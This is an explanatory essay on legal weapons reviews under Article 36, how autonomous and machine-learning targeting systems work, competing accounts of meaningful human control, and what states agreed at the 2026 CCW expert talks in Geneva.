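# Legal review of military AI before deployment and the meaning of human control

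## Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons and human control: the basics

A weapons review is a legal check that a state makes on a new weapon before its forces use it. The reviewers ask whether international law forbids the weapon altogether or only some ways of using it. This is fairly easy to answer for a rifle or a shell, which will behave next year much as it did in testing. Software that picks its own targets is harder to judge, and many governments now cite weapons reviews as a way to deal with it. They also face a demand, dating from 2013, that people keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, though there is no agreed definition of the phrase.

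Suppose an army launches a drone over thirty square kilometres of farmland to attack tanks. An officer has set the boundary, the flying time and the type of target. As the drone circles, software analyses its camera images, and when a vehicle scores highly enough as a tank, the drone dives on it without anyone approving the strike. The officer knew the drone would attack a tank if it found one, but not which tank, or exactly where or when. She also could not rule out that the software would mistake a tracked excavator for a tank.

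The case is invented, but weapons already in service come close to it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes two in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters in the air, needs no prior intelligence on its targets' locations. It orbits over an area, detects radar emissions and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives at a radar that matches, but breaks off if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, compares its camera images with target types whose features its software learned before the strike.

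### Three rules for any attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Three of its rules matter most for a weapon like the drone.

Distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives and forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature, regardless of its current use. Other objects, such as a house or a bridge, can become military objectives through their location, intended purpose or use, and can lose that status again. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Software that identifies a bus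 only by its shape cannot detect this change. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A single tank parked against the wall of a full hospital is still a military objective, but bombing it there would very probably be unlawful.

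The rule on precautions in attack requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, beginning with checking that the target is military. If a second pass by a surveillance aircraft would settle whether a blurred shape is a tank or a tractor, and the aircraft is available, the commander has to send it.

No formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive. Somebody has to judge it for each target and place, and Sari reports wide agreement that current machines cannot make that judgment.

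### What Article 36 obliges states to do

The duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. As quoted in Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review*, it requires the state "to determine whether" using the weapon, means or method "would, in some or all circumstances," violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state.

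So the duty starts at the design stage, well before there is a finished weapon to test. The words "some or all" also let the reviewer give a more qualified answer than yes or no. Our drone might be lawful to use over empty desert but not over a town, and the reviewer can then approve it with conditions on where, when and against what targets it is used, or how it is supervised.

Article 36 does not lay down a procedure, as the ICRC notes in its guide to these reviews, so each state has to devise its own. Most seem not to have done so. When Jevglevskaja wrote, 174 states were parties to the Protocol, and she could confirm a review process in at least twenty states, including the United States, which has signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Israel, also not a party, has publicly presented its approach to reviews. Jevglevskaja names China and Brazil among the states that have doubted the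 usefulness of such reviews for autonomous weapons.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means applying force to it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it in US Department of Defense policy, in the ICRC's papers and among campaigners, though diplomats still argue over individual verbs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US definitions depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on the weapon's technical sophistication.

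The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how an autonomous weapon triggers a strike. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, and strikes if they match. This doesn't require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition, since pressure on a plate sets it off and nobody chooses the victim. So do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. A drone, on the other hand, can use a good deal of AI for navigation, or for staying locked on a target that a person has picked, without being an autonomous weapon.

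Most autonomous weapons in service work under tight limits. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The drone over farmland has only one of these limits, which is that its target is military by nature.

A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets or actions for a human who decides. The same recognition software could be used in an autonomous drone, where a match triggers the strike, or in a decision-support system, where the match appears on a screen, perhaps in a ranked list, and an officer chooses whether to attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI raises concerns that these systems produce unreliable output and that people rely on it too heavily. An officer who approves every match within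 seconds still counts as the one who decides, so the legal category is a poor guide to how much judgment the officer exercises.

### What machine learning changes

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Harpy's signature library is close to this because people assembled it, and a reviewer could in principle check it entry by entry.

Nobody can write a comparable list for what a tank looks like from the air, in any weather, half hidden under a net. Instead, engineers collect examples, called training data, such as a hundred thousand aerial pictures that people have labelled "tank" or "not tank". The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often millions of them. At first the parameters are arbitrary, so the model's answers are too. A training program feeds in pictures, compares the model's answers with the labels, and shifts each parameter slightly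 in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the formula sorts the training pictures well and, if the data were good, new pictures too. Self-driving cars use much the same technique with different training data, as the reference entry *Warfare* (2026) points out.

The rule for recognising a tank is now spread across all those numbers. In general no single parameter stands for "gun barrel" or "tracks", and a reviewer who printed them all out would still not know why the model mistook an excavator for a tank. Researchers have tools that partly explain a model's output, but none is as dependable as reading a written rule. The model may also have learned something other than what its makers intended. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on mud and most of the lorries on tarmac, the model may have learned to associate mud with tanks. Sari writes that the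 software classifies by proxy features, which stand in for the legally relevant ones.

A reviewer therefore depends heavily on testing, which means running many cases through the model and counting the mistakes. The count is a good guide only to the model's performance on cases that resemble those tested. Distribution shift occurs when the data in use differ from the data used for training and testing, for example because the season has changed, the camera is different, or the enemy has started welding cages onto its tanks.

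A frozen model's parameters do not change in use, so the deployed version is the one that testers examined. A model with in-situ learning, or online learning, keeps adjusting its parameters while it operates, and after a week in use it may no longer be the model that reviewers approved. Lundgren and Wood think that such weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that armed forces need before putting them into service. They raise this point to argue against including such learning in the definition of autonomy, because that would condemn autonomous weapons by definition. The ICRC goes further and makes a legal argument. If learning changes how a weapon works after activation, users may be unable to predict or limit its effects, and the weapon may then be indiscriminate by nature, which IHL forbids. Freezing the model answers that objection but does not make the model easier to interpret.

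### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence. The note describes an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Such an aircraft would be roughly the same as the drone in the farmland example. Meanwhile, a defence minister was assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

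The group asked what "control" meant if both statements could be true. It observed that somebody always sets a few parameters for a mission, and that this alone is not enough. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and named some minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

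The paper also linked human involvement to weapons reviews. Britain reviews its new weapons but did not publish the results. The group argued that if reviewers treated human involvement as a condition for passing, the ministry would have to define it, since it was hard to see how the review could work otherwise.

UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, records in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that people had spoken of "human control" over weapons before 2013, but it credits the group with the longer phrase. It also noticed that speakers were already dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether they meant control over an attack, a weapon or some of its functions. One of the concept's originators, in remarks for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, insists that control means a set of processes and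 rules, not a physical hold on the weapon. Rival definitions have since multiplied. United States policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of "control".

Diplomats took up the phrase in Geneva, at meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the treaty in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks on autonomous weapons involve 128 states and require consensus, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, so a single government can block a text. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which the parties set up in 2016, does most of the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties also hold a Review Conference every five years. Human Rights Watch's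 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged the November 2026 conference to open treaty negotiations. The conference instead gave the experts two more years and left the legal status of any instrument undecided, Anews reported.

### Before launch and after it

The officer with the drone can do part of her legal work in advance. In his Lieber Institute post, Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. Before launch, people can decide that tanks are lawful targets, build the profile and set the score that counts as a match. But nobody has found a particular vehicle yet, so the drone must later confirm on its own that the vehicle it finds is a tank.

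The ICRC holds that people may not hand legal judgements to a machine. It concludes that, before activating a weapon, users must satisfy themselves that every strike it could make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it operates. Sari objects that on this reasoning no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. His objection is strongest in cases like the farmland and weaker for a ship's gun on the open sea, where almost anything that comes in low at the speed of a missile is a missile, so knowing the category of target nearly settles the individual case. The ICRC's proposed limits on place, duration and type of target would push use towards cases like the ship's gun.

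Somebody has to know before launch how the system will behave afterwards. Sari would let a system take over a verification task only where the operator can anticipate how it will perform the task and can account for the result. A state can look for that knowledge in a weapons review, using test results and away from combat. But the officer has to exercise control later, over a system that may have changed and in a place where nobody tested it. This raises the question of whether a review before use can secure control during use.

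## What makes human control meaningful

Whether a review before use can ensure control during use depends on what control consists of. Lawyers, philosophers and research institutes have tried to define it, and two weapons illustrate where they agree and disagree.

Some warships have a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. The captain decides when to switch it on and sets the speed and course an object must have for the gun to fire. A sailor watches the display and can switch the gun off. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second reaches the ship in just over a minute, and several may arrive together. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* that navies use automatic modes so that simultaneous threats do not overwhelm a ship.

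The other is the drone over farmland, which now searches 400 square kilometres for six hours and dives on any tank it finds. The area contains villages and roads, and the radio link is poor, so the officer cannot count on calling the drone back. A brief from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes future weapons of roughly this kind. People would program and launch them, but the weapons would then be free to select their own targets over a wide area (CNAS, 2016).

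### Why approving every shot is not the test

Having a person approve each shot is the simplest form of human control, but it is not meaningful if that person knows nothing about the targets. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine someone in a room who has to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at the CCW, Roff and Moyes (who runs the group Article 36) hold that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly considered unacceptable. They add that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not provide that control. The US delegation in Geneva made a similar point when defending its preferred word, "judgment".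 It said that an operator who only approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

Real operators are better informed than the person with the light bulb, but perhaps not by much. Suppose an officer receives eighty proposed targets an hour, each with a cropped picture and a score, which leaves her 45 seconds for each one. She is free to reject any of them, but the screen gives her hardly any basis for doing so. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual difficulties: operators get limited knowledge from the system, have little time, and can be biased by the way it presents information. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that an operator may be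 able to influence one step of a process but not the steps that matter more morally. The officer, for example, can remove a target from the list but has no say in how the software compiled the list.

For this reason, the group Article 36 has extended its demand to decision-support systems. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules for them exist. They write that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, but their short statement gives no figures.

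Most accounts don't require a person to approve each shot. Nobody could deliberate over every missile in a salvo within a minute, but Horowitz and Scharre still count a ship's automated gun as under human control because people set its rules of engagement, decide to activate it, and watch it so that they can switch it off if the situation changes. They counted at least thirty countries with such supervised defences for ships, vehicles or ground bases, and noted that these had existed for decades without much controversy. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, meaning the trust a person can have in its performance. The crew's override is crude, so their control depends mostly on having good grounds to trust the gun.

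Trust in automated weapons can be misplaced. Early in the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real example of a failure that might leave nobody accountable, because the people in charge did not choose the targets that the system hit.

Some campaigners and scholars want stricter control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), concerns control over the selection and engagement of targets, not just the decision to deploy a weapon. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, proposed a strict standard in 2014. Under this standard, the commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change since the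 attack was planned. The commander must also have time to deliberate on the nature of the target and a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Read literally, the standard rules out both the ship's gun and the drone.

Horowitz and Scharre reply that warfare has never met such a standard. Commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. This is a good answer to the demand for full awareness and a guaranteed recall, but it does little to justify the drone, because the officer has not picked a particular tank, while someone who throws a rock has already picked a target.

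### What the user must know, and for how long

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how soldiers, pilots and sailors already use weapons, and arrived at three components of meaningful control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

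They do not expect one person to know everything. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the people who selected it, and each person is responsible for their own part. They also do not require that the weapon can be recalled, as long as trained operators understand how it works in a given environment and where it fails. The ship's gun meets these conditions. The drone might too, but only if the officer knew enough about 400 square kilometres for the next six hours to judge any strike there lawful, which would be difficult. In a statement from the same year, CNAS (2015) left open whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control.

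Roff and Moyes list four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context of use. A person has to act while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention has to remain possible. There must also be accountability to a certain standard. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may intervene, so a gun's speed alone does not exclude it. Transparency means that an operator can find out why the system did what it did. The drone's learned recognition model meets this requirement poorly because its parameters are unreadable.

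Roff and Moyes differ from Horowitz and Scharre mainly over what human control has to cover. Roff and Moyes require control over each individual attack, as international humanitarian law uses that term, and at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgment. In their view, a general's approval of a campaign is not enough, and an autonomous weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. Horowitz and Scharre treat the required level of control as an unsolved question.

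Much then depends on what counts as one attack. If the drone strikes a single column of tanks, one order may cover several vehicles. If it hits a tank in the north at nine and another in the south at one, Roff and Moyes would presumably see two attacks, and the second would need a fresh decision. They concede that the law sets no firm limit on how far apart the targets in one attack may be, or how long it may last. This worries them because a state could call the whole six-hour search "an attack" and treat the decision to launch as covering every strike. The wider the area and the longer the search, the less the commander can predict. They want the requirement of human control to keep states from stretching the legal meaning of "attack" in this way.

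### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophy of free will. They ask when people control their actions in a way that makes them responsible, and adopt the answer of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that the process leading to an action must be able to respond to reasons. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that he ought to go out, but be unable to act on that reason because of his fear. The process must also be the person's own, which it is not if someone has brainwashed or manipulated him.

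Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They turn the requirement to respond to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and the requirement of ownership into one they call tracing. Both are necessary for meaningful human control.

A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room, because the reading would have been higher had the room been warmer. Robert Nozick used this idea to explain knowledge, and the authors apply it to a system that a commander uses to find out whether there are children at a target. Two statements must hold:

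- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
- If no children were present, the system would not indicate that they were.

Both statements cover situations that may never have come up, so a good record doesn't prove them. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs had stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone that has learned to associate mud with tanks could do well in every test on muddy ground and still not be tracking tanks. The authors allow for systems that work with probabilities, provided they are reliable enough for the purpose, but give no numerical threshold.

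To meet the condition, the system must get the facts right and its behaviour must also follow the moral reasons of the relevant people. Suppose the officer wants to destroy tanks but would spare one whose crew had climbed out to surrender. Even a drone that recognises tanks perfectly fails to track her reason for attacking them if it dives on this one. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with engineering, where control usually means a causal link between the controller and the machine. Tracking depends instead on how well the machine's behaviour matches people's reasons and changes along with them. A perfect radio link therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine meets the condition, and a machine can meet it without anyone steering.

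The reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as the operator, and they can be bad reasons. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, is in control of it, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and is plainly guilty. So control in their sense does not make an attack lawful. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a system tracks them.

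Tracing links the effects of a machine to the people responsible for them. A drunk driver may have no control over her car when it crashes, but she chose to drink knowing she would drive, and her responsibility traces back to that choice. For an autonomous system, at least one person involved in its design or use must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

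For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, meaningful human control requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. They describe a case in which the programmers know exactly where a weapon fails but assume that the commander will answer for its use. The commander accepts that responsibility, but his training has led him to overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

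Peter Asaro, a philosopher, holds that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argues that following NATO's targeting procedures can be enough, even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance and ahead of time, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees the necessary understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. His list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, how quickly the staff could deactivate it, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well trained the operators are.

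On the open sea, the ship's gun should do well on both conditions. The captain wants to fire at whatever is about to hit the ship, and speed and course are a good guide to that there. If a friendly aircraft crosses the gun's field of fire, what triggers the gun no longer matches the captain's reason for firing. The drone does much worse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that a robot allowed to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They allowed that future weapons might be, given technical and institutional progress and the right restrictions on use. They also pointed out that changing the surroundings instead of the machine can improve tracking. For example, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may do well in a lane without them.

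### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

Changing the surroundings is one of three types of measure in Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The authors start from the user's uncertainty about the target, time and place of each strike, and set out what can reduce it or make up for it:

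- Limits on the weapon's use restrict its task, type of target, area, duration and effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safes.
- Controls on the environment mean using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out for as long as the operation lasts.
- Human–machine interaction lets the user supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

The legal standard they apply is whether the user has reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in an attack and can limit them as IHL requires. On the ship, all three measures are available. The gun fires only at objects with certain speeds and courses, there are few civilians on the open sea, and a sailor sits by the switch. For the drone, supervision is unreliable and nobody can clear 400 square kilometres of farmland of civilians, so control depends almost entirely on the limits on use. An army could reduce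 the area to five square kilometres and the time to twenty minutes, and the officer might then know enough. But the weapon could then no longer search a large area for hours, which is what the army wanted it to do.

In their summary, Boulanin and colleagues discuss the user's state of mind less than the philosophers do, but their measures can be written down and checked, such as a boundary, a time limit or an off switch. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a similar test based on time, geography and discernment, though discernment is harder to quantify than the other two.

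The 2020 report left open whether its measures should become rules, standards or best practices, but in its position paper of December 2025 the ICRC calls for legally binding rules that prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. An earlier version, from October, already contained a section on the "context-specific human assessments" that the ICRC thinks IHL requires. The ICRC does not want a complete ban; according to its advocacy paper (ICRC, 2026), the aim is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable weapons.

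These include weapons that target people. In proposals for the CCW's last expert session of 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, partly because they might strike soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt them. The prohibition would not affect the ship's gun. Because the drone targets tanks, it might still be allowed if it were limited to a much smaller area and a shorter flight. A drone that targeted soldiers would be forbidden even over a single field for five minutes, so tighter control would not make it permissible.

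### Objections to the phrase

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has argued that the phrase "meaningful human control" won wide support because nobody had to say what it required. States can all support the phrase even if one takes it to mean that a human approves every action, another that a human is able to veto, and a third that the original programming is control enough. On the loosest reading, a drone is under human control as soon as an engineer has written its target profile. Crootof proposes that existing humanitarian law set a minimum standard for interpreting the phrase, so that no reading can permit what the law already forbids.

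Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Ten years later, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law.

Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" regard some of its vagueness as useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for ICRAC, say its "constructive ambiguity" helps diplomats talk to each other and avoid arguing over where automation ends and autonomy begins. They agree that someone then has to define what the phrase requires. Article 36 (2016), the group behind the phrase, says it never offered a finished rule and describes the phrase as an approach for structuring debate. Roff and Moyes think the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the definition still needs work.

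Treaties already use words as imprecise as "meaningful". They forbid "excessive" civilian harm and demand "feasible" precautions without giving a number for either, and armies have given these words some content through manuals, training and legal advice. The same could happen with "meaningful" control, but it depends on people being able to see and criticise what armies do, and much of what is known about autonomous weapons is classified. Armies that keep their practice secret could also settle on the loosest reading. Roff and Moyes list as an open question how far current practice should determine what people expect in future.

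Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who has studied military targeting, makes a different objection. She thinks the debate focuses too much on the moment when a weapon selects and hits a target, whereas armed forces exercise control through a long process that includes setting goals, choosing targets, legal review and planning the mission. Horowitz and Scharre describe a strike that fits her point. Lawyers, staff and commanders approve a fixed target, a pilot flies there, and sensors and computers find the target and guide the bomb. The pilot alone seems to have rather little control, but the strike as a whole is the work of many people who knew what they were doing.

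This somewhat strengthens the case for the drone. Planners can find out where the villages are and when farmworkers are in the fields, and draw the boundary accordingly. But they cannot know in the morning which vehicles will be parked next to which houses at noon. Roff and Moyes accept that control has to begin with design and continue after the attack, but deny that decisions higher up can replace judgment at the tactical level. A process with many participants is also likely to have the problem Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which the programmers and the commander each rely on the other.

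Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, suggest a way to keep track of these people. Developers would keep a database of each autonomous capability in a system, such as navigation or target recognition, listing its known risks and what people must watch for at every stage from design and purchase to testing, training and deployment. The approach is modeled on aviation, where investigators of a collision search an aircraft's whole history for the technical failure and the humans responsible. They consider the usual question of whether a weapon counts as autonomous a poor guide to risk, because path planning is harmless in most systems, while software that only recommends targets may lead to many more civilian deaths. For the drone, their approach would focus on its target recognition and on how an error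 there combines with the ability to fly far from its operator. They call their categories a starting point.

### What most accounts share

The accounts give different verdicts on the drone, but most of them include four components in some form.

- Someone understands the system, including how it fails and what it is likely to meet where it is going. The accounts differ on whether one person must understand all this or a team can share it.
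- Limits on use keep what the system can do within what its users can foresee. These cover the type of target, the area, the duration and, where possible, the presence of civilians.
- Someone is able to intervene. This is the most disputed component, since Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall after launch, while ICRAC insists on a way to abort.
- An identifiable person is responsible for the use of the system and knows it beforehand.

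## What states agreed on human control in 2026

Governments negotiated a text about human control in Geneva from 2024 to 2026. In 2023 the parties to the CCW had asked the GGE for "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning building blocks for a later document, which might be a treaty or something weaker. The experts met for ten days a year and adopted their final report by consensus on Friday, 4 September 2026, though the meeting ran into early Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In the UN transcript of Friday's session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposes to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its last day.

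In den Bosch had introduced a draft in 2024, known as the rolling text, and kept revising it. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists versions from December 2025 and June 2026, a draft final report of 7 July, and a revision of 3 September, the day before adoption. Much of the drafts' wording was dropped under the consensus rule, so the drafts are a poor guide to the outcome. The account of the final elements below relies on descriptions the chair and delegations gave a week after adoption, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, rather than on the report's own wording. The record of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software.

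### Which weapons the text covers

Shortly before adoption, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to the United Nations transcript, the description depends on what a system "is capable of". The group considered but did not adopt wording about a system's purpose or primary function. An aircraft bought for reconnaissance therefore falls under the description if it can also find and attack targets by itself.

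A harder question was how specific a target must be before a person, rather than the machine, counts as having selected it. The paragraph distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a general set of potential targets. In den Bosch explained that the attackers must have determined such a group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they only name a category, the system still determines which objects to attack. On this reading, the farmland drone falls within the description because it searches for any tank, while a drone that could attack only the column of tanks its officer had found would presumably fall outside it.

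The distinction between a group and a category depends a good deal on the chair's spoken explanation. Colombia and Ireland later cited that explanation as part of the basis for further work, but the chair called the paragraph a working characterisation, and Türkiye noted that it does not prejudge future understandings.

### What became of the prohibitions

The experts began their last year with a draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), that contained several prohibitions. It prohibited using these weapons to attack civilians. It also barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring any that could not be used lawfully, except for the few they needed for training and developing countermeasures.

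On 3 September, In den Bosch removed from the July draft a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt partly with manufacturing. He explained why in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing obligations look optional. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. For the paragraph that took its number, he borrowed language from the CCW's preamble, which every party had already accepted.

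The final text also lacks a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that this ban had enjoyed broad support throughout the three years, and Brazil complained that the report failed even to recognise what existing law requires, as the United Nations transcript records. General humanitarian law still forbids indiscriminate weapons, and Panama stressed that nobody may read the new elements in a way that conflicts with that rule. But a critic of the farmland drone cannot cite a sentence about unpredictable autonomous weapons that both Russia and the United States have accepted, so the critic has to argue from the general rule, and the drone's owner can dispute that argument.

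States did not adopt the ICRC's proposed prohibition on systems that target people, which the ICRC (2026) later listed among the outstanding issues. They also seem not to have adopted its proposal to limit targets to objectives that are military by nature, since the ICRC describes the final text as recalling general principles and rules of IHL without specific operational guidance. The elements therefore do not specifically address the case of the civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while.

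### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states pressed in March 2026 for binding language requiring it throughout a weapon's life, but views remained sharply divided. The final report says states need "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict.

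Dropping "context-appropriate" probably changed little, because the adjective meant that the amount of control should fit the situation but did not specify how much each situation needed. The new word order may matter more. Grammatically, "human" now describes only the judgment, so a state might argue that a technical device, such as an electronic boundary that the drone cannot cross, supplies the control. Delegations with opposite aims, including Russia and Norway, still referred to human control afterwards.

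The stated purpose also limits the demand. If control serves compliance with the law, a state needs only as much control as compliance requires. This does not support moral objections to a machine deciding whom to kill, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final text dropped its reference to ethical considerations and narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL. In den Bosch and Brazil used the broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law. Under either wording, the elements do not cover a police force flying the same drone over a demonstration in peacetime.

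Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked delegations in 2025 whether using the term "context-appropriate" meant accepting that people may sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. The final report apparently accepts this. Italy welcomed it and told the preparatory meeting that people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". The officer's choice of boundary, flying time and target type could then count as control over every strike that follows.

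The report then lists measures for putting human control into practice. Norway called them basic and said one was missing, a requirement that a human authorise material changes to the mission and its targets. Under such a rule, a drone that found no tanks could not have decided on its own to search the next valley or attack lorries instead. On Friday evening, Türkiye was still explaining that it understood a paragraph on authorised mission parameters not to prevent a system from navigating or protecting itself within limits that a person had set. A week later, France and Norway both said the report lacked limits on changing these parameters. The paragraph seems to have been removed, or to have lost its substance, in the last few hours of the talks.

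### Testing, reviews and responsibility

Another group of measures is meant to reduce risk at various stages of a system's life. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that they all depend on the requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. He had changed the wording on 3 September to ensure that a system "can be understood" because, according to his explanation in the United Nations transcript, it is difficult to ensure that anyone understands it.

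Suppose the engineers could work out, given a week, how the drone's recognition model behaves over ploughed fields in the rain. The drone's effects can then be understood, even if the officer doesn't understand them when she launches it. Most scholarly accounts of control require that somebody involved in the attack actually understand them.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. At least one of these words was removed very late, since Armenia was still praising the draft's safeguards on reliability on Thursday afternoon. Some delegations had correctly objected that such terms have no agreed meaning in IHL. But Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had argued about an earlier draft that an adequate understanding of a system's effects depends on these properties. That seems right, because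 it is hard to see in what sense a model's effects "can be understood" if nobody can forecast its errors or trace them afterwards. States no longer have to read the four properties into the requirement, though they still may.

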